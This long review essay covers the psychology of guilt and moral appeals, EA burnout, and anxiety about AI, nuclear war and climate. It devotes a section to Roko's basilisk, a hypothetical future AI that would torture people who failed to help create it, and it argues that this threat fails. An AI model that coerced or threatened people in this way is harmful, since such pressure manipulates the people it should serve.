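People feel guilty when they notice that they have fallen short of their own moral standards, and guilt makes them want to put things right. A driver who has scratched a parked car, for example, can leave a note. People can also feel guilty about harm they did not cause, as survivors of disasters and lay-offs sometimes do. An appeal to guilt about AI would usually have to rely on this second kind, because few readers have built a dangerous AI.

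Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, describe a guilt appeal as having two parts, one that arouses guilt and one that offers a way to relieve it. Without the second part, people may avoid or reject the message, much as Witte expects frightened people to do when they see no remedy. People can also relieve their guilt too easily. Someone who signs a petition about AI, for example, may feel that she has done her share and ignore the next request.

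Peng and colleagues pooled 26 studies of guilt appeals with 7,512 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). That figure combines seven kinds of outcome, including guilt itself, so it does not measure persuasion alone. Appeals worked better when they suggested a way to make amends and less well when they blamed the reader. When the researchers considered several features of the appeals together, the difference for making amends was no longer statistically significant and the difference for blame was marginal. According to a press release carried by Neuroscience News, blaming people can make a guilt appeal backfire, but the analysis found only that it made the average effect smaller.

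Making people feel guiltier does not reliably persuade them. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that more intense appeals produced more guilt (r = 0.29, or a d of about 0.6), but the amount of guilt an appeal produced did not predict how much it changed attitudes or intentions. In the eight studies that measured anger, guilt appeals also made people angrier (r = 0.24, or a d of about 0.5).

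People can act from a sense of obligation without feeling guilty. *The Importance of Protesters' Morals* treats moral obligation as a key predictor of whether people join collective action, and distinguishes it from moral conviction, which comes earlier in the process. Someone might be convinced that reckless AI development is wrong without feeling that they personally have to protest. This link doesn't prove that obligation causes protest, since people who already plan to march may describe their plans as a duty. *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations* suggests that messages can create a sense of obligation by presenting climate damage as a moral wrong, though both of its American samples leaned liberal.

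### Why an appeal can work on average and still backfire

Moral appeals usually have a small positive effect on behaviour, according to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026), which summarises a meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and four colleagues. Appeals worked better when they described what other people do ("most others recycle") and when they stressed that not complying is wrong rather than that complying is good. Assertive language made them less effective. The researchers found no condition in which the average effect was negative.

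*Forced to Face the Truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 400 studies of moral reminders, a broad category that includes moral appeals, and found an average effect of g = 0.24. But in 12 per cent of the studies, the reminder significantly backfired.

Both results can be true because, as with fear appeals, the average effect can be positive even when some effects are negative. The table shows 100 invented experiments of equal size, each with an effect of either +0.3 or −0.3.

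| | Assertive appeals | Non-assertive appeals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with an effect of +0.3 | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Experiments with an effect of −0.3 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Average effect** | **0.18** | **0.28** | **0.23** |

Twelve of the 100 appeals backfired, and assertive appeals backfired five times as often as the others. Both types still have a positive average, so a campaigner who read only the bottom row would conclude that assertive language is safe but somewhat weaker, and might then use one of the ten assertive appeals that backfired.

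Chance probably can't explain all of the backfiring that Frohly and colleagues found. If moral reminders had no effect, about 2.5 per cent of studies would show a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction, and the share would be smaller if reminders usually helped. Results also varied widely across the guilt studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Peng and colleagues report, about 35 per cent of them would be below zero despite the average of 0.19, though many of those would be too small to matter.

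Frohly and colleagues found that information about the consequences of an action was particularly effective, while statements about what people ought to do (injunctive norms) were more likely to backfire. That fits Xu's finding about norms, if her example of what most people do is typical. *Framing Morality*, a review of 57 experiments, reports that moral appeals work best when they match the audience's values and sometimes backfire among people who know little about an issue or oppose the message on ideological grounds. In some experiments, non-moral arguments were at least as persuasive.

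### Why "you must" makes people angry

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, is one explanation for why assertive appeals are weak. People value being free to choose. When a message seems to take a choice away, they get angry and think of objections, and they may do the opposite to prove that they can.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies, many of which compared controlling language with milder wording. Controlling language increased anger (r = 0.21) and negative thoughts about the message (r = 0.17). Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (r = −0.18). Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no detectable difference to anger, though only six comparisons tested this. Stressing that it is wrong to do nothing may therefore provoke people less than telling them what to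 do, which would help to explain why Xu's team found that negative framing helped and assertive language hurt. *Should governments moralize health?* predicts that negative moral framing will provoke blame and resentment, but this is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result.

Controlling language probably reduces persuasion only slightly. If it does so only by making people angry, multiplying the two correlations for anger gives an effect of 0.21 × −0.23 = −0.05, equivalent to a d of about −0.1. Even this may overstate the effect, since people who disagreed with a message from the start were probably both angrier and harder to persuade.

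In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and their results broadly support the theory. The forceful messages used phrases such as "must" and "have to", while the milder ones used "could" and "consider" (Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). The forceful messages made people feel their freedom was threatened, and people who felt this were angrier and more critical. But that reaction was only weakly linked to persuasion, and messages with more of these forceful features did not produce stronger reactions.

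Ma and colleagues also left out messages about helping others, such as appeals for organ donors. People may resent orders about their own drinking more than orders about saving someone else's life. An appeal about AI concerns both the reader and other people, because extinction would kill everyone.

### Two versions of one appeal

No published experiment seems to have compared a moral appeal about AI with the same appeal in milder language, or with an appeal that left morality out. Such an experiment could use the two invented messages below, which describe the same danger, remedy and duty.

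- **Assertive:** "AI could kill everyone, and safety tests would reduce the danger. You must write to your representative this week to demand them. You know about the danger, so you have a duty to speak up, and you have no excuse for staying silent."
- **Non-assertive:** "AI could kill everyone, and safety tests would reduce the danger. You could write to your representative this week to ask for them. I think that those of us who know about the danger have a duty to speak up, but the decision is yours."

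The assertive version is predicted to make readers angrier and slightly less willing to write. If willingness differed by d = 0.1, researchers would need about 1,600 readers per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need many more to detect a difference in the number of letters sent, since few people would write after reading either version.

The milder version could also be less effective. *Language matters* reports that people complied more with a direct instruction than with a statement of what others approve of. The wording mattered for giving to charity, where the social norm was weak, but not for returning a favour, where it was strong. Some participants found the statements about approval vague. Few people think of writing to a politician about AI as a normal duty, so a direct instruction might help by making the request clear.

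Readers' responses may also change over time. *‘Distancers’ and ‘non‐distancers’?*, an analysis of moral messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that such messages can change behaviour quickly but may divide people later. An experiment that counted letters for a week would not detect that later division.

The wording of an appeal doesn't affect whether the duty exists. If Singer's principle is right and writing a letter would help, "you must" fairly describes the reader's position, even if it annoys her. A campaigner who believes this can honestly soften the message by saying that the decision is the reader's, since nobody can make her write. But implying that writing is kind and optional would mislead her, because the campaigner thinks that not writing is wrong.

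### When the duty has no end

Some people accept these arguments completely. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible and has directed money and workers to AI safety. Giving What We Can, which is part of this movement, warns that people who take the drowning child thought experiment too literally can end up dwelling on their guilt and doing nothing.

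A driver who scratches a car can make amends by leaving a note and paying for the damage. But if Joan believes that each $10,000 saves 100 billion expected lives, she can give away half her income and still see every meal out as a terrible failure. Nothing she does will fully relieve her guilt, and Peng and colleagues expect people to avoid or reject guilt when they have no way to make amends.

For some people this resembles scrupulosity, a persistent and distressing fear of having done wrong that clinicians often treat as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Others burn out, becoming exhausted, detached and less effective after prolonged stress at work. Essays by members of the movement show that both problems occur but not how often, because members who are coping have less reason to write. The essays also don't show that the arguments cause these problems. People who already tend to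 feel guilty may find a demanding morality especially convincing, and long hours can exhaust people in any job.

One of the movement's replies is that a fixed pledge lets people know when they have done what they promised, so they need not reconsider every purchase. Giving What We Can also recommends "manageable, meaningful action" and healthy boundaries. Others argue that people who rest will do more good over a lifetime than people who collapse. Singer himself accepted that people who wear themselves out become less effective. But this argument justifies rest only as a way to get more work done, so a scrupulous person may worry about whether she has earned each evening off.

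Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, goes further in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays he wrote years earlier. He argues that guilt is a poor long-term motivator and urges readers to stop using the word "should" to push themselves. They can work to prevent a catastrophe because they care about what it would destroy. This advice could suit people who still care about the problem once the guilt is gone. It is less useful to someone who finds that guilt was her only reason for working on AI, though she may be better off knowing that.

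Soares gives advice on how to live with a goal but does not settle whether Singer was right about duty. Someone with scrupulosity may be unable to leave that question open. She may repeatedly ask friends whether she has done enough, feel better for an hour, and then doubt their answer. Clinicians usually discourage seeking reassurance in this way and help patients tolerate the uncertainty, which a better estimate of the number of future lives would not remove.

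## The threat of punishment by a future AI

Roko's basilisk grew out of the guilt of donors who felt they could never give enough. On 22 July 2010, a user called Roko wrote on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, that some donors to the Singularity Institute, a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had given away so much that their partners threatened to leave them. The next day he posted what he called a solution to the "altruist's burden", in which he raised the possibility that a future AI would punish donors who had given less than they could.

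### What Roko argued

Roko had a benevolent AI in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed building an AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent those deaths would do more good the sooner it arrived. Roko suggested that such an AI might therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their entire disposable income.

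His argument needs all of these premises:

1. Someone will build a very powerful, benevolent AI, and it will prefer to have existed sooner.
2. It will be able to identify the people who knew it might exist and did not do all they could to help.
3. It will be able to harm those people, or copies of them if they have died.
4. People alive today can predict that it will do this.
5. The prediction makes some of them help more.
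6. The AI therefore has a reason to carry out the punishment.

According to the argument, people who have never heard of the AI are safe, because the prospect of punishment can't influence them. The argument is named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates instead of donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". In the version most people now know, the listener is supposed to help build the AI to escape punishment. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, the websites that spread this version never gave an example of anyone using the argument to raise money.

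Several premises are doubtful even without considering the AI's motive. An AI that arrived after a donor's death could punish only a copy of him, and making the copy would require a vast amount of information about him, most of which would no longer exist. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, adds that the threat works only on people who would regard the copy's pain as their own. That objection does not apply to people who are still alive when the AI arrives.

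The AI's benevolence also counts against the threat. Yudkowsky saw about zero probability that an AI with human values would torture people for not helping, and said he would build a different design if he expected one to do so. Roko thought a utilitarian AI might accept the injustice to save lives. But torture is itself a harm, so a utilitarian AI would inflict it only to save lives, and those lives would have to be in the past.

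### Why carrying out the threat gains nothing

By the time the AI exists, everyone will already have helped or failed to help. Torturing Martin for keeping his money would not change his past decision, and it would take resources the AI could use for something else. LessWrong commenters raised this objection at the time, according to the Alignment Forum.

People often punish to influence future behavior. A gangster who burns down a shop gets no money from its owner, but other shopkeepers pay because they fear the same treatment. An AI that already exists doesn't need anyone else to help create it, so it would have nobody to deter by punishing people who didn't help.

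Causal decision theory, the most popular theory of rational choice among people who study the subject, tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects. Nothing the AI does can affect the past, so this theory gives it no reason to carry out the threat. Roko relied on a different theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed for situations where two agents' choices are linked even though neither causes the other.

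The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing).

Now suppose Alice is playing against an exact copy of herself. The copy will do whatever she does, so each will get either $10 or $1. Under causal decision theory, she should still defect, because her choice doesn't cause the copy's. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, she should cooperate, because she is in effect choosing for both.

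Roko applied this reasoning to agents separated in time. Suppose Alice has the complete code of Bob, a program that somebody will run in the future. She can see that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she hates if she doesn't, so she has a reason to pay him although he doesn't exist yet. If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice would see in his code that he wouldn't bother to punish her, and she would keep her money. If he followed timeless decision theory, he could treat his decision as linked to her prediction of it, as in the game between copies, and so might have a reason to punish her.

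Anyone who thinks Alice should cooperate with her copy therefore can't dismiss the basilisk just by saying that the future doesn't cause the past. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2014 but argued that the threat fails for other reasons.

### How much each side would have to know

Alice can rely on her prediction because she has read Bob's code. Nobody can do this with a superintelligent AI, because nobody has written one. A person who imagines an AI that punishes people can't distinguish it from one that would let people believe in the threat and then not carry it out.

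The AI would prefer to bluff, because it would get the help without having to punish anyone. Yudkowsky compared this to a player who persuades an opponent to cooperate and then defects. To rule out a bluff, a person would need extremely detailed knowledge of the AI, and in his view there is "literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge needed" to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying.

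The table shows when an AI would benefit from being the kind that punishes. In this invented example, the AI gains 100 units from a person's help and loses 1 unit by punishing someone.

| The person | Gain to an AI that never punishes | Gain to an AI that punishes people who don't help |
|---|---|---|
| Can tell which kind of AI it will be, and gives in to real threats | 0 | 100 |
| Can tell which kind it will be, and refuses anyway | 0 | −1 |
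| Can't tell, and helps out of fear | 100 | 100 |
| Can't tell, and doesn't help | 0 | −1 |

An AI gains from punishing someone only if that person can tell a real threat from a bluff and would give in to a real one. Nobody who has heard of the basilisk can tell the difference. A frightened donor gives the same amount whether the AI would carry out the threat or is bluffing, so even his fear gives the AI no reason to punish anybody.

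### Why refusing removes the motive

Someone with Alice's knowledge could still protect herself by refusing to pay, whatever Bob threatens. Bob can predict her refusal, so he knows that a policy of punishing her would lose him a unit for no gain. In 2010 Yudkowsky recommended accepting every deal of this sort that benefits both sides and ignoring every attempt at blackmail.

A person can also resist a demand without refusing it outright. Yudkowsky gives the example of two people who have $10 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. If he thought $5 each was fair and the other player insisted on $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player could then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and so would gain nothing by demanding more than a fair share.

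The theory behind this advice is unfinished. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has worked out formally how an ideal agent would cooperate with others without becoming vulnerable to blackmail, nor has anyone shown that agents who follow theories like Yudkowsky's would give in to it. A more basic problem with the basilisk is that it requires a person who knows the AI's code, and no such person exists.

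In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a LessWrong user who opposed censorship on the site threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001 per cent each time a moderator censored a post. He planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers, which he thought might lead to harmful regulation. Yudkowsky ignored him, so the threat didn't change the site's policy, but ignoring him could not stop him from sending the emails. Unlike the imagined AI, this user already existed, could state his demand and might have wanted to be taken seriously next time, so he had an ordinary motive to follow through.

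### Multiplying a tiny probability by a terrible punishment

Someone who accepts these objections may still think there is a tiny chance they are wrong. If the punishment is bad enough, even a tiny chance might seem to justify giving money to an AI project. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal made a similar argument for religion in the seventeenth century. If God exists, believers may gain infinite happiness and unbelievers may lose it, whereas a religious life requires only finite sacrifices. On that reasoning, any probability above zero that God exists is enough to justify living religiously. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* compares the two arguments and treats thought experiments about superintelligent AI as a form of implicit religion.

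Suppose that giving $10,000 to the project would cost Joan 1 unit of well-being. She puts the harm of the punishment at one trillion units and its probability at one in a billion. If she doesn't give, her expected loss is:

10¹² × 1/10⁹ = 1,000 units

By this calculation, refusing is a thousand times worse than giving. Roko once suggested a probability of around 1 in 500, which would make the expected loss two billion units.

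Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007, shows what is wrong with always acting on such calculations. A stranger asks Joan for $5 and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. If she thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that his story is true, and he threatens to kill a quadrillion people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000. If she is more sceptical, he can name a larger number. Anyone who always acted on the calculation would have to pay every stranger who made a large enough threat.

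Joan could reply that the mugger's story becomes less believable as the number grows, since he can add zeros without adding any evidence. People disagree about whether its probability must fall fast enough to cancel the larger number. She could also ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but if a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death, on average one of them will die. The basilisk is in one respect less persuasive than the mugger, because the AI, unlike the mugger, does not exist and has demanded nothing. Anyone who tells the basilisk story can make the punishment as severe as he likes.

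### An AI that punishes the people who helped

The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe only because they hope for a reward. Similarly, an AI might punish the people who helped create it, perhaps because it hates existing, or because it is benevolent and wants to discourage people from giving in to blackmail. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and in 2020 Roko agreed that the objection to Pascal's wager also applies to his own argument.

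The table adds such an AI to Joan's calculation. It is as likely as the first AI and its punishment is as severe.

| | Joan gives | Joan doesn't give |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the gift | 1 | 0 |
| Expected loss from an AI that punishes people who didn't help | 0 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss from an AI that punishes people who helped | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Total expected loss** | **1,001** | **1,000** |

The two threats cancel out, leaving only the cost of the gift. Joan should therefore keep her money unless she has another reason to support the project.

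However, the cancellation fails if Joan thinks the first AI is more than 0.1 per cent likelier than the second, because giving is then the better choice again. A defender of the argument could say that an AI is more likely to be glad that it exists than to resent it. But being glad to exist is not a reason to punish anybody, as the earlier objections show. To support the claim that the first AI is likelier, the defender would need evidence about how future AIs will treat people who did or didn't help to build them, and nobody has any. The objection about motive is stronger than the arithmetical one because it doesn't require two unknown probabilities to be almost exactly equal.

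### How a ban made the argument famous

Yudkowsky replied within a day, calling Roko an idiot and telling him, partly in capital letters, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He then deleted Roko's post and the discussion below it. In a notice, he wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that he hoped its claims were false. His ban on the topic lasted until October 2015.

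Many outsiders took this as proof that Yudkowsky and his readers believed the argument. In 2014 he explained he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but had feared somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He also said he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly", and he called the deletion a huge mistake.

Moderators deleted later discussions too, and most of what they removed was arguments against the basilisk. The ban left outsiders to explain the basilisk, and RationalWiki became the main source of information, although its editors had misread Roko's argument as a case for supporting Yudkowsky's work. By 2014 the magazine *Slate* was calling the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic *xkcd* had made a joke about it. It has since appeared in the comedy series *Silicon Valley* and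 in a song by the musician Grimes.

The ban probably helped make the basilisk famous, since much of the coverage was about the ban. But one case doesn't show that bans usually fail, and as one LessWrong commenter observed, people never hear about the ones that work. The idea might also have spread without the ban, because people enjoy passing on a story that is supposed to be dangerous to hear.

### How many people were frightened

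The early evidence of distress comes from a few reports. Roko wrote in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares. News coverage and Wikipedia later described the nightmares as nervous breakdowns. The person then said, through another LessWrong user, that the anxiety had concerned a broader set of ideas about blackmail and simulation, had never amounted to a breakdown and had faded years earlier.

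In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky didn't say who had been harmed or how. RationalWiki's editors reported receiving emails from LessWrong readers who were distressed by the idea even though they knew it was silly, and wrote their article partly to help these readers. Roko left the site and later wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." These accounts show that some people suffered, but not how common this was.

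In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and members of related communities, about 1,600 people answered a question on whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. According to the results reproduced in RationalWiki's article, 8.8 per cent said yes, 11.8 per cent said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4 per cent said no.

The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about it. Of the 1,518 who answered, 804 gave some length of time, but 711 of them had worried for an hour or less. The other 93 had worried for a day or more, including 13 who had worried for a month or more. When asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 5 per cent said yes without qualification, and 72 per cent said no. The remaining 23 per cent thought the argument was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply.

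These figures are rough because the respondents chose to take part, some may have been joking, and eight of the 75 who called the argument correct also said they didn't know what it was. The most distressed readers may have skipped the questions or left the community. Even so, the survey supports Yudkowsky's defenders on the main point, that few readers took the threat seriously. It also suggests that a small minority worried for a long time.

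There is little evidence that the threat made people act on it. Respondents who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but they probably also worried about other dangers from AI, which could explain the difference. The most common donation among them was $10, which is hard to explain as a response to an AI that punishes anyone who gives less than everything. Nobody seems to have run a randomised experiment on the argument, so research on older threats has to serve as a guide.

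### Severe punishments that are unlikely to happen

The basilisk combines an extremely severe punishment with a very low probability. Criminologists have generally found that severity does not make up for low probability in the way a simple calculation of expected losses implies. By that calculation, a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine should deter people about as well as a certain fine of $100. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for deterrence is much better for a high chance of being caught than for longer sentences.

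Young people in Florida face much harsher sentences from their eighteenth birthday. If harsher sentences deter crime, offending should drop sharply that week. Lee and McCrary's *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* found a drop of only about 2 per cent. This may be partly because some of the young people didn't know how much the penalties would change, and a threat can't deter people who don't know about it.

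Making punishment more certain doesn't always work either. In a Hawaiian programme called HOPE, judges warned people on probation that every failed drug test would lead to a short, immediate stay in jail. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated it with 493 people, randomly assigning most to HOPE and the rest to ordinary probation. Within a year, the police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 per cent of the others. But Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) found no clear reduction in arrests when they tested the approach on about 1,500 people in four other states.

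This research suggests that making the AI's punishment worse would do little to change people's behaviour. Studies of probability neglect suggest the opposite, but most of their participants only imagined the risks, whereas the young people in Florida were deciding whether to break the law. People who commit crimes may also be more impulsive than people who read essays on decision theory.

### Belief in hell

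Hell is the closest parallel to the basilisk, because nobody has observed either punishment and both are supposed to follow from how a person lived. Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012) compared crime rates in 67 countries with surveys of 143,197 people. Crime was lower where more people believed in hell and higher where more people believed in heaven, after they adjusted for factors such as national wealth. Comparisons between countries can't show that belief in hell prevents crime, since countries also differ in their police, their history and how they record offences.

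Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016) measured behaviour directly in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu. Each of the 591 participants divided 30 coins between two cups. A die roll was supposed to decide where each coin went, but participants rolled in private and could cheat without being caught. People who thought of their god as more punishing and better informed about human behaviour put more coins in the cups of distant strangers who shared their religion, though this evidence is also correlational.

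Experiments that try to remind people of religion have been hard to replicate. In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Shariff and Norenzayan had 50 people unscramble sentences and then divide $10 with a stranger. Those whose sentences contained religious words gave $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 for the others. Gomes and McCullough (2015) found no such effect when they repeated the procedure with a much larger sample. A brief reminder of supernatural punishment, or a blog post about a vengeful AI, would therefore probably not change how much people give.

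Belief in hell may make people unhappier. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* (Shariff and Aknin, 2014) found that belief in hell was associated with less happiness and life satisfaction, in comparisons between countries and between individuals. In an experiment, people who wrote about hell felt worse afterwards than people who wrote about heaven or an unrelated subject, but the experiment measured only short-term mood.

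Religious people who fear hell usually learn about it as children, from people they trust, and their religion also offers them forgiveness. Belief in the basilisk lacks that early support, and the basilisk offers no forgiveness. The threat seems more likely to upset the few people who take it seriously than to make many people donate.

### Trying not to think about it

In his reply, Yudkowsky told readers that thinking about the AI in enough detail would put them in danger. Someone who believes that has to keep checking whether she is thinking about the AI. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes. They told some students not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. These students still thought of a white bear more than once a minute. When later allowed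 to think of white bears, they did so more often than students who had been told to from the start.

The finding that suppressed thoughts return has held up better than many others from that period. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) pooled 31 studies and found that these thoughts tended to come back after suppression. But suppression isn't always harmful. Mamat and Anderson (2023) trained 120 adults for three days to stop thinking about particular events. Those who practised on their own fears found them less vivid and less distressing afterwards, with no sign of a rebound.

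The results may differ because the instructions did. Mamat and Anderson's participants looked at a word that reminded them of the fear and practised blocking the thought that followed, whereas Wegner's students had to watch for a thought that could appear at any moment. A reader afraid of the basilisk is more like one of Wegner's students, but she also worries that each lapse might be punished. The ban would have made her fear harder to overcome, because the moderators also deleted counterarguments that might have ended it.

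## Anxiety, despair and drastic action

Most people who worry about AI fear a catastrophe or job loss, not a vengeful machine. Someone who fears extinction is harder to reassure than someone who fears Roko's basilisk, because serious researchers also fear extinction and nobody can prove them wrong.

That fear can still be useful. Suppose Joan comes to believe there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime. She is upset for several days, writes to her representative, sets up a monthly donation and goes back to her normal life. Martin reaches the same estimate but can't stop thinking about it. He checks for news of new models before he gets out of bed, and he lies awake over forecasts he has already read. After some months he decides that nothing will help, and he stops looking for work and seeing friends.

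Joan worried and then made a plan. Martin had persistent anxiety, which continued after there was nothing left to decide, and then despair. They gave the same estimate of the risk, so a high estimate doesn't by itself show that somebody is in distress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 57 per cent of the matched respondents at the Harvard talk put the risk at 40 per cent or higher before Nate Soares spoke. The survey covered their beliefs and priorities, and some of them may have been as calm as Joan.

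### Uncertainty and lack of control

Not knowing whether something bad will happen can be more stressful than knowing that it will. De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 volunteers play a computer game in which they guessed whether there was a snake under a rock. Whenever there was a snake, they received a painful electric shock. Stress peaked when the chance of a shock was about 50 per cent and was lower when the shock was certain.

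Those volunteers found out within seconds, but a person who fears AI may wait decades, and forecasters can replace a prediction that fails this year with one for a later date. Clinicians call the tendency to find not knowing unbearable "intolerance of uncertainty", and people with more of it tend to worry more. Like people with scrupulosity, they often seek reassurance, for example by reading another forecast.

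Lack of control can turn anxiety into helplessness. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that most dogs given shocks they couldn't stop later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. The psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they reversed this explanation, arguing that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged harm and that animals can learn they have some control. If people are similar, someone who feels helpless may need to see their own actions make a difference to something, and telling them they aren't helpless may do little.

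### What the AI anxiety scales measure

Many studies of AI anxiety use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. Participants rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of university music students, lists the scale's four parts.

| Part of the scale | Number of statements | Subject |
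|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning about AI and using it |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking over people's work |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse and unforeseen effects on society |
| AI configuration | 3 | Humanlike AI |

One of the original statements mentions AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, but none mentions extinction, so the total score is a poor guide to fear of catastrophe. Someone who strongly agreed with all eight statements about learning and strongly disagreed with the rest would score 69, while someone who did the same for the four statements about misuse and unforeseen effects would score only 45.

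*ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) reports how 109 school students responded to 11 of the statements, which covered learning and jobs. They averaged 3.09 on the learning statements, below the neutral midpoint of 4. They were somewhat more worried about jobs, but no statement averaged above 4.46, which suggests mild concern at most.

The scale also can't show clinical distress. It measures how far people agree with statements that AI makes them anxious, and it has no established score above which a person probably needs treatment. The GAD-7, a common screening questionnaire for anxiety, measures how often in the past two weeks people have had problems such as being unable to stop worrying. A score of 10 or more out of 21 is usually a reason for a fuller assessment. Even a high score wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because an anxious person may attach existing anxiety to whatever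 is in the news.

Fear of losing one's job to AI has received more attention than fear of extinction. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, cites a 2024 report in which 41 per cent of American workers worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete. These were workers in general, not patients. The review also describes "Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction", a proposed name, not a recognised diagnosis, for a combination of worthlessness, helplessness, resentment and fear of job loss.

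Polls give only a rough idea of how many people worry that AI will cause human extinction. In a YouGov poll from mid-2025, 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, but some of them may rarely think about it. Results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Biały and colleagues give a figure of 34 per cent of Americans when discussing existential risk. That figure appears to come from a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which 34 per cent expected highly capable AI to be harmful on balance, but only 12 per cent chose the answer that mentioned possible extinction.

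Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire to ask 300 people about existential dread, and reported that 96 per cent had a fear of death connected with AI. A figure that high suggests the questions picked up passing unease as well as suffering. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have established how many people have a clinical anxiety disorder centred on extinction from AI.

*'I think I have AI anxiety'* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who had a persistent sense of unease about AI but no panic attacks or clinical anxiety. Many worried people probably resemble this patient.

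### Nuclear war and climate change

Researchers have studied two older fears of global catastrophe for much longer. In a yearly survey of American high-school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7 per cent in 1976 to 31 per cent in 1982. By then, about a third agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetime.

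The worry may have harmed some people. Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish teenagers for five years and found that those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder later. The researchers could not tell whether the fear caused the disorders or was an early sign of them.

Worry about nuclear war usually didn't lead to action. In a 1987 review, the psychologist Susan Fiske concluded that the typical American thought a nuclear war would be horrific but seldom thought about it and did nothing to prevent it. Activists worried more and were more confident that citizens could influence policy. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons.

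The best-known survey of feelings about climate change is Hickman, Marks and colleagues' *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021). It covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, for example by affecting sleep or concentration. More than half agreed that humanity is doomed. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was failing them.

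These figures are alarming, but they aren't rates of illness. Hickman and colleagues wrote their own questions instead of using a clinical measure, and their respondents came from online panels. Scientific American's *Therapists Are Reckoning with Eco-anxiety* notes that eco-anxiety is not an official diagnosis. Hickman and colleagues also didn't ask what the young people had done about climate change.

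Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) studied 12,246 people in 32 countries. People with more climate anxiety had worse mental well-being in 31 of the countries. They did more everyday things for the environment, such as saving energy, in 24 countries, but were more involved in activism in only 12, possibly because protest is dangerous or hard to join in some places. An earlier American study by Clayton and Karazsia (2020) found no link between climate anxiety and behaviour. All of these results are correlational.

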